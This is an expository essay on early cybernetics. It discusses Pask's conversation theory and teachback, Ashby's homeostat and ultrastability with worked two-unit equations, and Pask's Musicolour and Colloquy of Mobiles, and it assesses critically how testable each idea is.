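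Joan goes back to the topics that oscillation depends on, because repeating the explanation would not help Martin much. She has the model display the radiators as well as the boiler, and he sees that the radiators stay hot after the boiler turns off. In his second teachback, he derives the overshoot at the top and then, without help, the one at the bottom. Joan asks about a case she has not explained, a room with no lag. Martin correctly says that the boiler would flick on and off and the room would stay very close to 20. They have now reached an understanding. Joan has changed her view of what Martin knows, but not her concept of oscillation.

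Carol, the second apprentice, has repaired thermostats before. In her model the temperature also swings between 19 and 21 every 40 minutes, and the graph is identical to Joan's. But Carol has set the lag to zero, and her thermostat turns the boiler on at 19 and off at 21. Real thermostats often have a gap like this, though usually a smaller one, to stop the boiler from switching too often. Carol derives the oscillation from switching and the gap, without any overshoot.

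Joan's mesh has no topic called "gap", so she cannot check Carol's derivation by looking it up. She asks Carol to teach her the derivation and then teaches it back. To see whether their procedures differ, they double the heating rate in both models. Joan's room now swings between 19 and 22, while Carol's still swings between 19 and 21, but faster. The two models had agreed perfectly because of the numbers Joan and Carol had chosen.

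Each of them then derives oscillation in the other's way, and Joan adds the gap to her mesh as a fifth topic and links it directly to oscillation. Her concept of oscillation has changed, so when a customer complains about a room that is too hot and then too cold, she now checks the thermostat first, where she used to blame the radiators. Carol, who would have looked only at the thermostat, now considers the radiators too. This mutual adaptation happened because Joan asked for the derivation after their answers matched.

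Neither of them has learned which cause is at work in a particular house. To find out, they would have to time the radiators and record the temperatures at which the boiler switches.

### Notation and predictions

Few people have read Pask's books closely. Scott writes in *Conversation, Individuals and Concepts* (2009) that the technical language keeps out all but the most dedicated students. Pangaro's online *Pask Collection* sorts Pask's writings by difficulty and puts the books last, under the heading "Maximum Investment". But Glanville, another of Pask's interpreters, holds in *And he was magic* (2001) that the ideas themselves are simple at heart and that a reader's response to them should be "of course!" Pask's notation sometimes added to the difficulty. He described the notation of his 1975 book as "almost obsessive", and a year later he dropped one of its symbols as misleading.

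The difficulty matters because critics cannot refute a claim if they are unsure what it means. Davis and Francis (2023), in *Conversation Theory*, find few published commentaries on the theory, most of them favourable, and report abundant evidence for it. Pangaro, an admirer, thinks researchers have not explored its strengths or weaknesses enough. His judgement is safer, because the lack of serious criticism may only mean that few people have looked for flaws.

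Pask insisted that experiments could prove his theory wrong. He predicted that a learner who has understood a topic will keep her concept of it as long as the same conversation lasts, and that the concept will hold up fairly well against interference from other material. He reported that experiments generally supported his main hypotheses. But a defender could save the first prediction from any counterexample by saying that a learner who forgets never understood. For a fair test, the experimenter has to score the teachback before testing memory and leave the score unchanged afterward.

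Other parts of the theory would be harder to refute. Pask said his account of memory needed some mechanism for short-term storage and that "almost any mechanism would do". He also claimed to have unified behaviourist, cognitive and several other schools of psychology. These claims may mean the theory is very general, or that it rules out very little.

His claim that conversation conserves consciousness is weaker still. According to Pangaro, Pask used "consciousness" to mean the awareness people share when they have reached an agreement, and he compared its conservation to that of mass and energy in physics. Physicists can test conservation of energy by comparing the energy in a closed system before and after an event. Pask relied on the fact that a conversation changes people and that they carry the change away with them, but a lasting change doesn't show that anything is conserved.

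In the preface to his 1976 book, Pask wrote that most of his group's discoveries restated what well-informed educators already believed. Good teachers knew long before him that a pupil can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Pask defined how such a pupil differs from one who understands, and gave teachers a routine for detecting the difference.

### Can a learner pass by paraphrase?

Martin failed his first teachback because he had memorised a rule. If he had memorised the derivation instead, he might have passed without understanding it. For example, Joan could have told him that the radiators stay hot after the boiler goes off, and he could have replied that heat keeps arriving once the boiler has stopped. Rewording an explanation is weak evidence of understanding, especially now that language models can reword any explanation on request. Building a model is a better test, but Martin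 might have passed that too by copying Joan's settings.

Joan's best evidence came from questions she had not already answered for Martin, about the weaker boiler and the room with no lag. A learner who can only paraphrase the lesson has no basis for answering them. No number of such questions can make her certain that Martin understands, for the same reason that no series of tests can identify one of von Foerster's non-trivial machines. But each question that differs from the lesson rules out some of the ways he might be bluffing, so the reliability of teachback depends on the questions the teacher thinks to ask.

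Some people also fail teachback although they know what they are doing. Pask accepted from Piaget's work that children may be able to explain something by handling objects before they can put it into words, and learners can meet his requirement by building a model. However, a mechanic who can tell from the sound of an engine which part has worn out, but cannot derive the diagnosis, still does not understand the fault by Pask's definition. Most car owners would rather take their car to her than to somebody who can explain engines but not repair them.

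Teachback also affects what it measures. Martin reached his understanding partly because Joan made him explain himself. This helps teachers but complicates research. If pupils who do teachback remember more than pupils who do not, the reason may be that they spent more time on the material or practised recalling it. Pask acknowledged that his belief in the fundamental importance of understanding "could be faulted".

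### Interactions of actors theory

In the late 1980s, Pask began to develop a broader theory, called interactions of actors theory, partly with the systems theorist Gerard de Zeeuw. The Cybernetics Society's *Gordon Pask* presents it as the moving counterpart of conversation theory, whose meshes looked like static models of sticks and balls. The society calls the older theory kinematic and the newer one kinetic. In mechanics, kinematics describes how things move, and kinetics adds the forces that move them.

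A strict conversation has a beginning and an end, but Pask held that interaction between actors goes on indefinitely. Each actor has its own time, and no two actors have quite the same concept, because their histories differ. Actors may come to depend on each other while remaining distinct, and they may agree to disagree. In 1995 Pask added that like concepts repel each other and unlike concepts attract.

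Some of this describes ordinary life better than the strict conversation does. A couple married for thirty years never made a contract to learn an agreed list of topics, and they may get along well while disagreeing about money or religion. But an agreement to disagree is easier to picture between people with different opinions than between two people who want to buy the same house.

The later theory is also much less testable than the earlier one. If an interaction has no end, the observer has no obvious moment at which to record that somebody has understood. It is also unclear what would count as measuring the repulsive force between two concepts, as physicists can do for two electric charges.

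In *Conversation and Design*, Glanville finds it unclear what Pask meant by parts of the theory, which was still incomplete when Pask died. In their *Foreword*, the editors of a collection of his papers say they concentrated on work that had peaked twenty years earlier because they regarded conversation theory, which took shape between 1970 and 1975, as his masterpiece.

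## Ashby's homeostat and ultrastability

Joan and Carol adapted to each other by asking for and giving reasons, but Ashby's homeostat, which he first described in print in 1948, adapts without them. Its parts act on one another, and a part that drifts too far switches to new random settings until the drifting stops.

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used the homeostat to explain how a nervous system that obeys ordinary physics can learn. His standard example was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. The kitten may walk almost into the flames, spit at them, or crouch and stalk them, but it eventually learns to sit where it stays warm without getting burned. Its skin temperature is an essential variable, Ashby's term for a quantity that must stay within limits for the system to survive.

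### Four needles and four switches

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that swings like a needle. Each unit sends out an electric current in proportion to how far its needle has turned from the centre. The current passes through coils beside the other three needles and pushes them. Each connection has one setting for how much of the current gets through and another for its direction, so a needle that swings right may push its neighbour either right or left.

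Under some settings, the needles settle at the centre and return there if somebody pushes them away. Under others, each movement sets off a larger one until the needles are far from the centre.

Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch, a device that telephone exchanges used for finding a free line. The switch has 25 positions, and each position gives the unit a set of values for its incoming connections. Ashby took these values from a published table of random numbers. When a unit's needle turns about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the unit's switch moves to the next position every two or three seconds until the needle comes back. The four switches together have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

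### A fast loop and a slow loop

The homeostat has two feedback loops that run at different speeds. In the fast loop, the needles push one another continuously. In the slow loop, a needle that leaves its limits changes its unit's settings, and the new settings change how the needles push one another. Di Paolo (2006) describes the same arrangement in an organism. The fast loop runs through the organism's senses, movements and surroundings, and the slow one runs from its essential variables to whatever governs its behaviour. The slow loop acts only when the essential variables leave their limits.

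Ashby called a system with this arrangement ultrastable, because it regains stability by changing its own settings whenever an essential variable leaves its limits. He compared it with an ordinary automatic pilot connected to the aircraft's ailerons the wrong way round, which makes every roll worse until the aircraft crashes. An ultrastable pilot connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would trigger its switches, which would keep moving until they reached a connection that levelled the aircraft.

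Ultrastability works only if the switches move before the damage is fatal. Ashby described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. When she was younger, her mother had several times smelled burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against the hot stove. Her skin burned as easily as anyone's, but without pain she did not move away in time.

### Two units, worked through

Two units are enough to show how one part can adapt to another. Let x₁ and x₂ be the positions of the two needles, in degrees from the centre:

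rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + a·x₂
rate of change of x₂ = −x₂ + b·x₁

The first term on the right of each line draws a needle back towards the centre. The setting a on unit 1 fixes how strongly needle 2 pushes needle 1, and the setting b on unit 2 fixes how strongly needle 1 pushes needle 2.

To find out when the pair is stable, suppose both positions grow or shrink in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time. Putting this into the two equations gives (λ + 1)² = a·b, so λ = −1 ± √(a·b). If a·b is greater than 1, one value of λ is positive and the needles move further and further from the centre. If a·b is between 0 and 1, both values are negative and the needles return to the centre. If a·b is negative, the square root is imaginary, so the needles swing back and forth while the −1 makes the swings die out. The pair is therefore stable whenever a·b is below 1.

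Suppose a is 2 and b is 1, so that a·b is 2. Unit 1 has no switch, and unit 2's switch moves when its needle is 10 degrees from the centre. If both needles start 1 degree from the centre, needle 2 reaches 10 degrees after about six seconds, when needle 1 is at 14 degrees. The switch then moves. Suppose it changes b to −1, so that a·b is −2. Needle 2 turns back at once, while needle 1 goes out to about 14.5 degrees before following it. Five seconds later, both needles are within 0.15 degrees of the centre.

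Only unit 2 changed its settings. Needle 1 moves differently afterwards, but *a* is still 2 and unit 1 responds to any given push exactly as it did before. The adaptation is one-sided, even though each unit affects the other and both needles end up within limits.

The pair can also settle when unit 2's setting is positive. With b at 0.4, a·b is 0.8 and the needles come to rest, although each pushes the other further in the direction it is already going. Ashby used a similar example in 1956 to warn that positive feedback does not always cause a runaway. Fewer values of b work when unit 1's setting, a, is larger. If unit 2's switch draws b evenly from −1 to 1, three-quarters of the possible values work when a is 2, but only 55 percent when a is 10.

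### Ashby's demonstrations

Ashby ran a similar test on the real machine. He joined two units, set the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and let unit 1's switch set the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. When he reversed his own setting, the system became unstable, and the first new switch position restored stability. When he reversed it again, the switch had to move three times. Each time, unit 1 ended up responding to needle 2 in the opposite direction, which compensated for Ashby's reversal. He compared this to a rat that has learned to turn right for food and then has to learn to turn left.

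He also tried complications that he had not thought of while building the machine. In one test, he joined two needles with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable and went through new settings until it settled. When Ashby removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

In another demonstration, Ashby trained the machine as if it were an animal. He pushed needle 1 and watched needle 2. If needle 2 moved in the same direction, he punished the machine by forcing needle 3 to an extreme position, which set off the switches. This happened in the first two tests. In the next three, needle 2 moved the opposite way.

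Ashby pointed out that training always puts the trainer, or some device doing the same job, inside the feedback loop. This is close to von Foerster's later point about observers. But Ashby followed a rule he had fixed in advance, and he remarked that a sheet of glass can do the trainer's job, as when a pike keeps hitting the pane between itself and some minnows. When Ashby trained the homeostat, only the machine adapted, whereas musicians who played with Pask's light show, Musicolour, changed their playing in response to it.

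Ashby illustrated these tests with sample tracings of the needles. The tracings prove that the machine can recover, but a single tracing cannot show how many moves it usually needs. According to the Cybernetics Society, Horace Townsend has since written a Java simulation of the homeostat with a virtual four-pen chart recorder. The simulation makes it easy to repeat the runs and count the moves, but it follows Ashby's rules, so it cannot test whether brains follow them too.

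### Do animals adapt like this?

Ashby drew evidence from nature from the zoologist Herbert Jennings's observations of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When Jennings sent carmine dye grains at it, the animal first bent aside. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the water current that was carrying them in, and if that failed, it shrank into its tube. When it came out again and met more grains, it shrank back at once without trying the milder responses first. Eventually it broke loose and swam away. Jennings concluded that an organism under harmful conditions will keep changing its behaviour until something relieves it, "provided such a condition exists."

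*Stentor* resembles the homeostat, but it usually tries its responses in the same order, starting with those that take little effort and ending with the one that makes it abandon its home. Evolution seems to have set this order, whereas Ashby's switches step through random values.

Ashby went further and argued that organisms must be ultrastable. If a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on Monday and speeds it up in every test on Tuesday, something must have changed overnight and stayed constant during each day, because each day's results were consistent. This reasoning holds for any system that obeys fixed laws, but it proves only that organisms have internal settings that sometimes jump. The claim that they find good settings by blind search rests on a separate assumption, that they adapt by trial and error in which each trial is "only different" from the last and no better. That assumption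 doesn't fit a kitten that notices the heat growing as it approaches a fire, because the change in heat can guide its next move.

Ashby also counted the failures that the homeostat shares with animals as evidence that it resembles a brain. It cannot avoid a danger that arrives without warning, just as an animal cannot avoid a poison it can't taste. This evidence is weak, since nearly any device that learns from warnings will fail when there are none.

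### Each part can veto the whole

In 1956 Ashby gave a simpler account of why the homeostat works. If two coupled parts are both at rest, each must be at rest under the conditions the other provides. If either moves, it changes the other's conditions, and the other will usually start to move as well. Ashby said "picturesquely" that each part has a power of veto over the states in which the whole can rest.

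Ashby divided the homeostat into the needles on one side and the relay and switches on the other. The needles can rest either at the centre or far out to one side. The switches keep moving as long as the relay is on, and the relay goes off only when the needles are at or near the centre. So if the needles come to rest far from the centre, the switches keep moving, which changes the connections and sets the needles in motion again. The homeostat therefore settles only when the needles rest near the centre, and nobody has to work out which settings will produce that result.

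The veto explains how a simple device can control a complicated one, but a part has a veto only if it has been built to keep changing under conditions that do not suit it. In the two-unit example, unit 1 has no switch, so it could not veto any position in which its needle stuck. The heater set to 22 degrees and the cooler set to 18 can both run all day in a room that stays at 20, and neither vetoes the result. This is one reason equilibrium is a poor proxy for agreement on goals.

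Jennings's proviso also matters here, because a veto rules out bad resting states but does not guarantee that a good one exists. Suppose the heater and the cooler have different target temperatures and switches like the homeostat's, so that each changes its settings until the room reaches its target. They will never both stop changing their settings.

Ashby also believed that isolated systems governed by fixed laws always move towards equilibrium. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never settle. It suggests replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor", which also covers repeating cycles such as von Foerster's pair of numbers. The correction does not affect the veto argument, which only concerns what must be true if a system does come to rest.

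### Why blind search takes too long

The homeostat has no memory of its earlier successes. If it adapts to one situation, then to a second, and is then returned to the first, it has to adapt all over again. Ashby contrasted this with a child, who does not forget two times two by learning two times three.

Ashby got round this by reversing one of the machine's connections from time to time, so that it operated in two situations in turn. Any setting that worked in only one of them was lost at the next reversal, and the machine kept the first setting that worked in both. In his example, this was the second position the switch reached.

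Random search for one setting that suits every situation becomes impractical as the number of situations grows. Suppose a random setting has an independent one-in-ten chance of suiting each situation, and the machine takes a second on average to find one that suits a single situation. A random setting then has one chance in 10ᴺ of suiting N situations, so the average search takes 10ᴺ⁻¹ seconds. That is 100 seconds for three situations and about 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

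The same problem arises within a single situation if there are many parts. Ashby imagined 1,000 variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any given second, and compared three ways in which they might all settle:

| How the variables settle | Average time |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each staying settled | about 33 minutes |
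| All at once but independently, each staying settled | about 11 seconds |

Ashby gave the second figure as eight minutes and the third as half a second. Both are slips. His own formula for the second gives 1,000 ÷ ½, or 2,000 seconds, and the third is too short because even a single variable needs two seconds on average. The errors do not change his conclusion, because the first figure is still far larger than the other two.

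Ashby also tested small systems with randomly chosen connections. With two variables, about one system in four was stable, or three in four if each variable was stable on its own. He suspected that large random systems would hardly ever be stable, though he admitted that these results "prove little." A homeostat the size of a brain would practically never find a stable state.

Ashby concluded that the parts of a large adaptive system can be only partly joined. Related actions have to be coordinated, but each part must also be able to settle separately and keep what it has found while others go on searching. A learner driver's car swerves whenever she changes gear, and part of becoming skilled is making her steering independent of her gear changes. Something similar probably applies to two partners. If a tutor changes the topic, pace and style of its questions all at once, and the pupil changes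 her habits in reply, neither has much chance of keeping what worked.

### Models, language and preferences

The search takes so long because the homeostat gets almost no information from a failed trial. The relay signals that the needle is too far out, but not which setting would bring it back. Partners who can talk to each other do much better, which Ashby illustrated with the children's game "Hot or Cold?" Tom, blindfolded, looks for an object the others have hidden. Rob can see it and tells him whether he is getting warmer or colder. If there are 1,000 hiding places and Tom tries them one by one, he will need about 500 tries on average. If each of Rob's answers rules out half of the remaining places, ten answers are enough.

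The game depends on Rob knowing where the object is and wanting Tom to find it. If Rob wanted to keep it hidden, he could use the same words to send Tom the wrong way. The homeostat has no equivalent of this deception, because a current cannot be a lie, so it does not help explain when partners should believe each other.

The units also do not represent one another. In the two-unit example, the new value of b suits a setting of a = 2 in unit 1, but unit 2 contains no estimate of a and cannot predict what would happen if a rose to 10. Conant and Ashby later argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They used "model" in a thin sense, which requires only that the regulator's responses correspond to the states of the system, so a settled homeostat may qualify even though it looks like a counterexample. Joan had a model of Martin in a stronger sense, since she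 could predict what he would say about a room with no lag and then check whether she was right.

Ashby set the homeostat's limits himself and acknowledged it. In 1956 he wrote that "outside considerations" had already fixed the goals of the regulators in his book, and that he was concerned only with how to reach them. In *Comments on the Cybernetics of Stability and Regulation in Social Systems*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Pask, Ben-Eli (1976) found this approach correct as far as it goes but inadequate for societies and other evolving systems, because it assumes the goals are already set.

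Ashby showed how a goal can change. Suppose an ultrastable system keeps its input between 0 and 10, and a sensor reports some outside quantity q to it as 5q − 20. The system will then hold q between 4 and 6. If somebody changes the sensor so that it reports 5q + 5, the same system will hold q between −1 and 1. Whoever controls the sensor can therefore change the goal without changing any setting inside the system. Moving a thermostat's sensor into a draught has the same effect. A person given altered readings may eventually notice and object, because she has views about what the temperature should be. The homeostat has limits but no such views, so it would work just as well for whoever had moved the sensor.

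## Musicolour and the Colloquy of Mobiles

In the early 1950s, Pask and the physicist Robin McKinnon-Wood built Musicolour, a machine that turned a pianist's playing into moving coloured light. The homeostat stops changing its settings once its needles are back near the centre, whereas Musicolour discouraged repetition. When the playing became monotonous, the lights gradually stopped responding and stayed that way until the pianist played something different, so the pianist and the machine adapted to each other.

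Pask's later exhibit, the Colloquy of Mobiles, was a group of hanging figures that signalled to one another with light and sound at a London exhibition in 1968. Like Musicolour, it was a demonstration machine. Most accounts of how the two machines behaved go back to Pask's *A Comment, a Case History and a Plan*, written in 1967 and published in *Cybernetics, Art and Ideas* (Reichardt, 1971). Rosen (2008) provides the most useful outside check in *The control of control*, comparing Pask's memories with the letters, programmes and press cuttings in his archive in Vienna. Some of the differences are small. For example, Pask dated one Musicolour show to 1955, but the programme is for January 1954.

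### How Musicolour worked

Pask and McKinnon-Wood had earlier tried to build a machine that would write down a tune while somebody played it on the piano. It failed, partly because the pianist could not keep exact time with a metronome. They then began building a metronome that followed the pianist. It estimated where the last bar line had fallen, compared that with the spacing of the accented beats, and kept resetting its standard for what counted as an accent. McKinnon-Wood said later that they had to accept "that people are cussed and machines are inflexible", and they decided to make the machine more flexible.

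Builders had been making colour organs, which play light as well as sound, since the eighteenth century, and some of them assumed that each note had its own colour. Pask thought the relation between sound and light was personal and that a performer learned it while performing. He wanted a machine that the performer could train until it translated her playing into light in a way that suited her.

Musicolour picked up the piano through a microphone and passed the sound to five filters, each of which detected some property of it. Each filter had eight settings, giving 32,768 (8⁵) combinations. If a filter's signal exceeded a threshold, the machine changed the lights by switching or dimming lamps and moving coloured and patterned screens in front of them.

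The thresholds changed during the performance. According to Pask, a repeated sound gradually lost its effect, which he called boredom. In an invented example, a chord produces a signal of 10 in one filter, whose threshold starts at 6 and rises by 1 after each response. The lights respond the first four times the chord is played. By the fifth, the threshold has reached 10, so the signal no longer exceeds it and the lights don't respond.

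Pask's printed threshold rule appears to produce the opposite of boredom. As written, it would make the filter easier to set off each time, so the lights would keep responding to a repeated chord. The most likely explanation is an error in the paper. Pangaro and McLeish report in *Colloquy of Mobiles 2018 Project* that one of the paper's flowcharts for the Colloquy has "yes" and "no" swapped. Rosen also found that Pask and McKinnon-Wood tested Musicolour with a gramophone record, which gives the same performance every time, and timed how long the boredom took to set in. They could hardly have done this if the thresholds had moved as printed.

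The filters also changed their settings. Each filter kept a setting for at least about five seconds, then moved to the one with the highest sum of time since last use and figure of merit. The figure of merit is a score for how well a setting has done.

This trace illustrates the rule with invented numbers. For brevity, the filter has four settings instead of eight and applies the rule every five seconds, and the merits stay fixed. The filter has just moved from B to A, and it left C five seconds ago and D ten seconds ago. Each cell shows the merit plus the waiting time in seconds.

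| Time | A (merit 4) | B (merit 13) | C (merit 7) | D (merit 1) | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0 + 4 = 4 | 5 + 13 = 18 | 10 + 7 = 17 | 15 + 1 = 16 | B |
| 10 s | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0 + 13 = 13 | 15 + 7 = 22 | 20 + 1 = 21 | C |
| 15 s | 10 + 4 = 14 | 5 + 13 = 18 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 25 + 1 = 26 | D |
| 20 s | 15 + 4 = 19 | 10 + 13 = 23 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 0 + 1 = 1 | B |

The filter visits D despite its very low merit because D has waited longest. If the trace continues, the filter visits B four times in its first ten moves and each of the others twice. Merit therefore affects how often a setting comes up, but the waiting time ensures that every setting comes up eventually.

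The filter also stays longer in a setting with a high merit. If B's merit were 30, the filter would remain in B for 15 seconds before moving to C. But no fixed merit could keep it there indefinitely, because the other settings' waiting times keep growing. A pianist who managed to raise the merit of a setting she liked would get it more often and for longer, but not permanently.

Pask's notes from 1954 mention a pedal with which the performer could impose her preferences on the machine, and Rosen concludes that the two could in principle settle on a fixed relation between sound and light. Under the published rule, this can happen only if the merit keeps rising as fast as the waiting times. Either the machine changed over the years or one of the two descriptions is incomplete.

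The rule has no random element, unlike the homeostat's settings. Pask rejected random changes because he expected a performer to mistake them for replies to her playing, then try and fail to fit them into her idea of how the machine worked.

### Performers and audiences

The first public performance that Rosen could document took place on 12 January 1954 at the Boltons Theatre Club in Kensington. It was a puppet play about a cowboy and a shabby Guy Fawkes who crash on the moon. The pianist, Jone Parry, controlled the lights and some of the puppets through Musicolour. One puppet came loose, and parts of it fell into the audience. Pask later admitted that marionettes and Musicolour were "unhappy bedfellows".

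Pask observed that performers at first controlled the machine with tricks they could describe, and later treated it as an extension of themselves. He had noted something similar about Parry in 1954. She found it almost impossible to explain her training of the machine in terms of loudness or rhythm, and thought that musical terms such as "mood" and "brilliance" better described what it responded to.

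In the same year, Pask described the machine as the performer's partner in conversation, about two decades before he published conversation theory. Neither partner could have passed a teachback, though, because Musicolour could not explain anything and Parry could operate it but not explain it.

Pask also reported that the machine could be disturbed in ways hidden from the performer, and that performers tolerated more of this as their rapport with it grew. He took this as a sign of how closely performer and machine had become joined. A pianist with a good feel for the machine might correct for a disturbance without thinking, but she might also have stopped watching the lights closely, or have come to accept anything they did as an answer. Pask could have distinguished these explanations by recording whether she changed her playing after a disturbance and how quickly the lights returned to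 what she wanted.

The claim that both sides adapted has a similar problem. As Rosen points out, the better the musician and the machine matched, the less an outsider could tell how far each had adjusted to the other. The gramophone isolated the machine's adaptation, because a record does not adapt and any change in the lights while it played was due to the machine. To isolate the pianist's adaptation, Pask needed her to play to a Musicolour with its thresholds and settings frozen, so that any change in the relationship was due to her. He could also have run the lights from a recording of an earlier evening without telling her. If she had felt the same rapport, that feeling would not have depended on the machine's responses to her. He reported no such comparisons.

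Pask did not report how many people he had observed, or how many of them developed a rapport with the machine. Many people who tried Musicolour gave up because they could not stand the uncertainty at the beginning. The stories about rapport therefore come from those who stayed, who were probably more patient and better at improvising. They show what an enthusiastic performer could achieve, but not how a typical performer would do.

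The audience had less information than the performer, since they could see the lights but had no part in controlling them. Theatre critics were unimpressed. One wrote in *The Freethinker* in January 1954 that he "failed to receive an impression". Another, who saw a later show, found the effect pleasing as a novelty and noticed that a note did not always produce the same colours. But he denied that the machine was interpreting music, arguing that it responded to the frequency and loudness of sounds, which reveal little about what the music expresses.

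Newspapers of the time reported that Musicolour's lights changed between deep blue and red for a waltz, pink and white for a quickstep, deep red and orange for a samba, and blue and purple for a blues. This fits Pask's idea that a pianist and the machine could work out a shared code, but it would fit a machine with fixed responses equally well, since a samba and a waltz differ in tempo and rhythm whoever is playing. A better test would be to have two pianists train the machine separately and see whether their waltzes produced different colours.

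Musicolour toured theatres, clubs and ballrooms in two small vans until 1957. Pask found that dance-hall audiences saw only a lighting effect. People dancing to a band had no reason to wonder whether the lights were influencing the pianist. Their reaction shows that the adaptation mattered only to the performer inside the loop, and that anyone who wanted to study it had to observe her.

Pask measured success by whether the performer became completely absorbed in the exchange and whether she widened her musical repertoire. Somebody could have measured the second by recording a pianist's improvisations before and after a month with the machine and counting the rhythms and keys she used. McKinnon-Wood, looking back, asked whether they had built a device that amplified variety, and answered, "Perhaps." Pask, whose company was putting on the shows, was less cautious. His programme notes for the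 Boltons performance claimed that the machine had "quite literally, all the properties of a living organism."

The machine also reflected Pask's opinion that people constantly look for novelty. A pianist who agreed would welcome its declining response to repetition, but one who wanted a steady blue light through every verse of a hymn would have to use the pedal or vary the hymn. Pask later applied the idea of adjusting a challenge to the person's progress in SAKI, his machine for training keyboard operators.

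### The five mobiles

The Colloquy of Mobiles was shown from August to October 1968 in *Cybernetic Serendipity*, an exhibition at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London. Pask described it as an aesthetically potent environment, meaning one that encourages people to explore it, learn about it and form ideas about it. He accepted that a painting can do this too, but the exchange between a painting and its viewer takes place in the viewer's head. If the environment responds, part of the exchange happens in the open, where a scientist can observe it. Pask later had learners build models for the same reason.

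Five mobiles hung from a metal frame, and motors could turn them. Pask called two of them male and three female. The males were slim aluminium boxes with light sensors hanging from them and a car headlamp in the middle. The theatre designer Yolanda Sonnabend made the females, which were translucent fibreglass shells lit from inside. Pask's colleagues Tony Watts and Mark Dowson built the machinery and the control circuits, mostly from relays and simple electronics.

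Each mobile had two drives, quantities that built up in its circuits and that it was designed to reduce. Pask labelled them O and P, after the colours orange and puce. A male reduced its O drive by getting orange light onto a particular sensor on its own body. It could not do this alone, because its lamp pointed outwards. A female had a movable mirror but no beam of its own.

Fernández (2005), in *Gordon Pask: Cybernetic Polymath*, quotes Pask's description of a meeting between the two, and Pangaro and McLeish set out a more detailed version. Combined, they give this sequence:

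1. A male turns back and forth, flashing its lamp in a pattern that signals which drive it is trying to reduce.
2. The flashes fall on a female's sensor. If its own drive is the same one, the female stops turning and makes a sound in time with the flashes.
3. The male's circuits detect that the sound matches its flashes. It stops and shines a steady beam.
4. The female tilts its mirror up and down until the beam reflects onto the correct sensor on the male.
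5. The male makes a sound, both drives fall, and the female stores the angle of its mirror. Both start turning again.

The steady beam raises the male's O drive at first, and only the reflected light brings it down. If the female does not find the correct angle quickly, the meeting ends and the male is further from its goal than before.

The correct angle depended on the partner. Male I needed orange light on sensor C, but another male might need orange on sensor D and puce on C. One of the two males used its upper sensors where the other used its lower ones. With two males and two colours, a female had four cases to learn, and an angle that had worked with one male would send the other's beam to the wrong place. Pask designed the mobiles to use what they had stored to reach their goals with less effort each time.

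It is uncertain how much of this the exhibited machine did. Fernández notes that Pask had trouble getting the mobiles to tell colours apart, and that the surviving documents do not establish how much the mobiles learned or which circuits they used to do it. Rosen says that the machine was simpler than the published flowcharts show. Pask wrote the paper before he built the Colloquy, and later readers have treated much of what he planned as a report of what he built.

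Fernández also criticises the strongly gendered story that Pask told about the mobiles. The mechanism would work the same way if he had called them lamps and mirrors, and he offered other readings, including cocktail-party chatter and a discussion among bizarre philosophers. The sexual reading probably helped visitors see purposes in the machine. As with von Foerster's shoelaces, describing a purpose ("it is looking for a mate") is easier than describing the relays.

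### The conflict between the males

So far the lamp and the mirror cooperate, and each reaches its goal. Pask also required that the mobiles' goals be partly incompatible. If the goals had all been compatible, each male could have stayed paired with a convenient female, and the rest of the group would not have affected them. If the goals had been completely incompatible, no female would ever have reflected a male's light.

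The two males hung from the same rotating support, so their goals could conflict. If male I had just found a female that answered its signal, it needed the support to stop, while male II, still searching, needed it to keep turning. The males could also block each other's light signals. The females outnumbered the males, so a shortage of partners was not the main source of conflict.

Pask first planned to settle these disputes with an aggression display between the males, but he had not worked out its details. He replaced it with a majority decision device, a circuit whose output matches the majority of its inputs. The mobiles needed some such rule because a motor must either run or stop.

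A display and a majority device would have treated the males differently. In animals, rivals often use displays to judge each other's strength or determination, and the weaker one backs down. A display between the mobiles might have depended on the size of their drives, so that a male with a high drive would get its way over one with a low drive. A majority device with one vote per input ignores such differences, so male I with a drive of 9 and male II with a drive of 2 would each have one vote. Two males who disagree would also tie, so the device needs at least one other input, or a default, to break the tie.

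Neither method changes the males' goals. The device determines which goal the support serves at a given moment. The males can take turns because the loser's drive lasts until the support is free, and the winner's drive falls once the beam has reached its sensor. The heater and the cooler cannot take turns, because a room warm enough to satisfy the heater triggers the cooler. This limits how far the Colloquy can serve as a model for people whose goals conflict permanently.

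The males had nothing to bargain with and no need to persuade the females. Pask built a conflict of goals into a group of communicating machines, which he did not do in the strict conversation, but he handled the conflict outside the communication. The mobiles exchanged light and sound to cooperate, and a separate circuit determined what happened when they could not.

### Did visitors join the conversation?

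Visitors to the exhibition could take part using torches and mirrors. A visitor who flashed a torch in the right way could stand in for a male, and one with a mirror could stand in for a female. Visitors had to work out for themselves what the signals meant, and even those who didn't understand them affected the mobiles. Rosen points out that the visitors' torches interfered with the learning that was supposed to make each meeting quicker, so the males and females kept having to start again.

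Pask recalled in 1982 that visitors had stayed for hours, danced with the mobiles, and formed alliances with them and with one another. But Dowson told Rosen in 2005 that he doubted whether the public had understood the mobiles' behaviour or could influence it effectively. He thought nobody could have got a clear idea of how the mobiles interacted just by watching them.

Von Foerster's argument about non-trivial machines makes Dowson's doubt plausible. Each mobile responded according to drives and stored angles that visitors could not see, and the other mobiles were changing at the same time. Dowson also had less reason than Pask to remember the exhibit's conversations as a success, although he was speaking 37 years later. Both men may be right, since some visitors may have stayed for hours without understanding much.

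Reichardt, who organised the exhibition, gives its total attendance as 60,000, or about 750 a day if it opened every day. That figure covers the whole gallery, and nobody counted how many people stopped at the Colloquy or for how long. If twenty people had spent an afternoon with the mobiles, Pask could have remembered them vividly, but they would have been only one in every 3,000 visitors.

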